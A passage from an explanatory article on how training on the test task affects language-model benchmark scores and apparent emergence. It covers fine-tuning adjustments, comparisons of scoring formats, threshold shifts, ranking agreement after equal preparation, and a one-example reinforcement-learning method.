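The result held when the team moved the dividing date by two months in either direction. It also held on MMLU when they gave each newer model its best learning rate and left the older models with standard settings.

They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the untuned older models on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. In another test, they used a program to classify models as newer or older from their compute and accuracy alone. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

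The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, tuning only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. One reason may be that the tuning questions mostly had four options. When the researchers removed six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. On MATH Level 5, the lead only shrank from 1.6 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest this may be because those problems contain far more mathematical notation than the tuning data, but they did not test this.

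### Telling practice from leaks

Newer models might also lead because their training data contained more leaked questions. To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by likelihood, as lettered multiple-choice questions. They also switched MMLU from lettered questions to likelihood scoring. Memorising the answers should help a model in both formats, whereas practice with lettered questions should help only in the multiple-choice format.

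| Benchmark | Gap by likelihood (points) | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the multiple-choice gaps before tuning are statistically significant. All the models tuned for this test were trained on the questions collected for MMLU, yet the gap on HellaSwag also closed. HellaSwag tests the ability to predict how everyday scenes continue, so the useful part of the training was probably the multiple-choice format.

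The test does not rule out leaked questions that came with the letter of the answer, because a model that memorised the letter would gain only in the multiple-choice format. Two newer benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, are less open to this problem. Hugging Face considered both free of contamination, because access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was very new. Newer models still led by about 1.5 points on each, and the lead disappeared after tuning.

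Likelihood scoring can also miss real differences in knowledge. According to Gu and colleagues, the largest Llama 3 model they tested scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge in the multiple-choice format but only 69.0% by likelihood. They also collected published scores for an older and a newer model:

| ARC Challenge, 25 examples | Llama 2 13B (older) | Llama 3 8B (newer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By likelihood | 59.4% | 60.2% |
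| Multiple-choice format | 67.6% | 78.6% |

The newer model might be better at choosing answers by letter, or it might know more science that likelihood scoring fails to detect. Some questions are also nearly impossible to answer without seeing the answer choices, such as those that include "none of the above".

The format that gives higher scores depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without examples in the prompt. On ARC Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% in the multiple-choice format and 41.5% by likelihood. On HellaSwag, they averaged 34.4% and 70.8%. HellaSwag is therefore the better evidence against leaks, because likelihood scoring works well on it and memorised answers should have given newer models a visible lead.

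The most useful format also changes with model size. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) judged test formats by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. They compared pairs of test set-ups that differed only in format. Likelihood scoring won 76% of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters and 61% for three models with 7 to 9 billion, while the multiple-choice format went from winning 20% to 38%. Three larger models are too few to establish a trend, but the change matches what Gu and colleagues found. A developer who uses one format for every size will probably get misleading scores for either the smallest or the largest models.

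### How practice moves the threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied emergence using only the models from before November 2023, which had probably been trained the least on the kind of task being tested. They tested these models at several points during fine-tuning. Each time, they estimated the point of emergence and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The table gives the results for MMLU.

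| Tuning examples | 0 | 6,400 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute at which accuracy starts to rise (FLOPs) | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| R² of the straight line | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The threshold fell to about 1/23 of its original value, roughly from the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 examples lowered the threshold from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and R² rose from 0.52 to 0.86.

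Before they were tuned on the kind of task being tested, the Pythia models all scored at about chance on MMLU, so there was no sign that making them larger helped. After tuning, their scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

The jump on MMLU remained even when the researchers used the Brier score, a continuous metric. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag showed no threshold under likelihood scoring, but in the multiple-choice format both had one at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs, whether measured by accuracy or the Brier score. The models and questions were the same in both formats, so the jump must have come from the format. This is some of the strongest evidence for any explanation of a particular emergent ability, though it applies only to tests with lettered options.

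Tuning lowered the threshold on MMLU but may not have removed it. By the usual formula, the two smallest Pythia models were trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁰ and 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, both below the threshold found after tuning on 64,000 examples. Two models are too few to show whether performance is still flat in that range. The higher R² does not show this either. A straight line fits badly when several models are on a flat stretch, so the fit would improve as the threshold moved down, even if the curve kept its shape.

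Differences in practice also cannot fully explain a jump within one family. Within both the GPT-3 and PaLM families, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the large models probably had no more practice than the small ones. But a large model may learn more from the same practice, as Huang and colleagues found with rare tasks. If lettered questions are rare in ordinary pretraining text, only large models will learn to answer them, and smaller models will learn too if a developer adds more of these questions. On this account, the threshold depends on both the model's size and the amount of practice.

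### Revealing an ability or teaching it

On MMLU, fine-tuning probably helps models mostly by showing them how to use what they already know. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the fine-tuning questions for MMLU are largely about reading comprehension. These questions contain little of the law or medicine that MMLU tests, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining.

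GSM8K is different because its tuning data came to about 200 million tokens of mathematics, far more than a model should need to learn what an answer looks like. The prompts also already contained five worked examples. Tuning on that much mathematics may well have taught the smaller models to solve problems they previously could not. If so, their earlier failures reflected a real lack of ability, and the lower threshold applies to models with different training.

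Equal scores after tuning therefore do not prove that the models were equally capable beforehand. Two people who speak French equally well after a year of lessons may have started at different levels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal conclusion depends on the assumption that practice eventually stops helping and that they gave every model enough to reach that point. They take the fact that the older models caught up as some evidence for this. But the older models would also have caught up if the newer ones had learned more mathematics from better data and the tuning supplied what the older ones lacked.

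These possibilities are hard to separate because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define training on the test task broadly. Their definition includes choosing pretraining text by benchmark scores, which may improve a model in ways unrelated to the form of a test. It therefore covers some of what other researchers would call better training data.

### Ranking models after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same adjustment more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 tuned models, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models before and after fine-tuning.

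They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 76% of model pairs before tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Tuning also brought the rankings closer to how well the models predict ordinary text. On Word in Context, the benchmark of word meanings, agreement with a ranking by perplexity on recent Wikipedia articles rose from 0.20 to 0.71. For base models, even perplexity measured before tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that tuning brings out differences that already existed between the models.

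A single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after tuning, compared with 70% before, and models' scores on that factor rose with pretraining compute. Much of the apparent variety in what models are good at may therefore come from differences in how much they trained on each kind of task. But these results concern how the models rank, not how abruptly their scores rise with compute. The benchmarks could all rank the models identically even if every score jumped at the same amount of compute.

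The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of problems during tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the remaining benchmarks may be ones where tuning works unusually well. In a July 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a complement to ordinary testing, which remains the better guide to how a model will perform as released.

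### Tasks without training data

The adjustment requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks no longer provide. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that this data can be expensive or unavailable, and that making the models comparable usually takes a lot of tuning. Correcting for training on private data that only one developer has would also be difficult. Some commercial developers do not readily let outsiders fine-tune their models.

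The choice of training data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel, who were not involved in the earlier studies, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by choosing different fine-tuning data.

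They propose a method that needs only one labelled example:

1. Train the model on that example by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.
2. Continue on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and the reward goes to the answers that match its most common one.

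With this method, the choice of the single example changed MATH500 accuracy by less than one point. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the test questions and tested them on both halves. The scores were almost the same, so the gain was not specific to the questions used in training.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model built for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In the published results, those versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model had the same preparation, the average lead almost disappeared, but the version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept its advantage.

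The base model received only one correct answer, so it must have relied mainly on what it had already learned. This supports the view that tuning reveals existing abilities. However, many of the models it caught up with had already been trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, so the preparation may have given the base model the same real improvement that they got from that training.

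On a clinical diagnosis benchmark with no separate training set, models that had scored poorly became about as accurate as human doctors after this preparation. The method could in principle extend the threshold experiments to other tasks that lack training data, but Wang and Heckel used it only to compare models. It is also likely to work worst on the models that matter most for emergence. If a small model almost never finds the right answer, its most common answer is usually wrong, and rewarding that answer teaches it nothing useful about the task.
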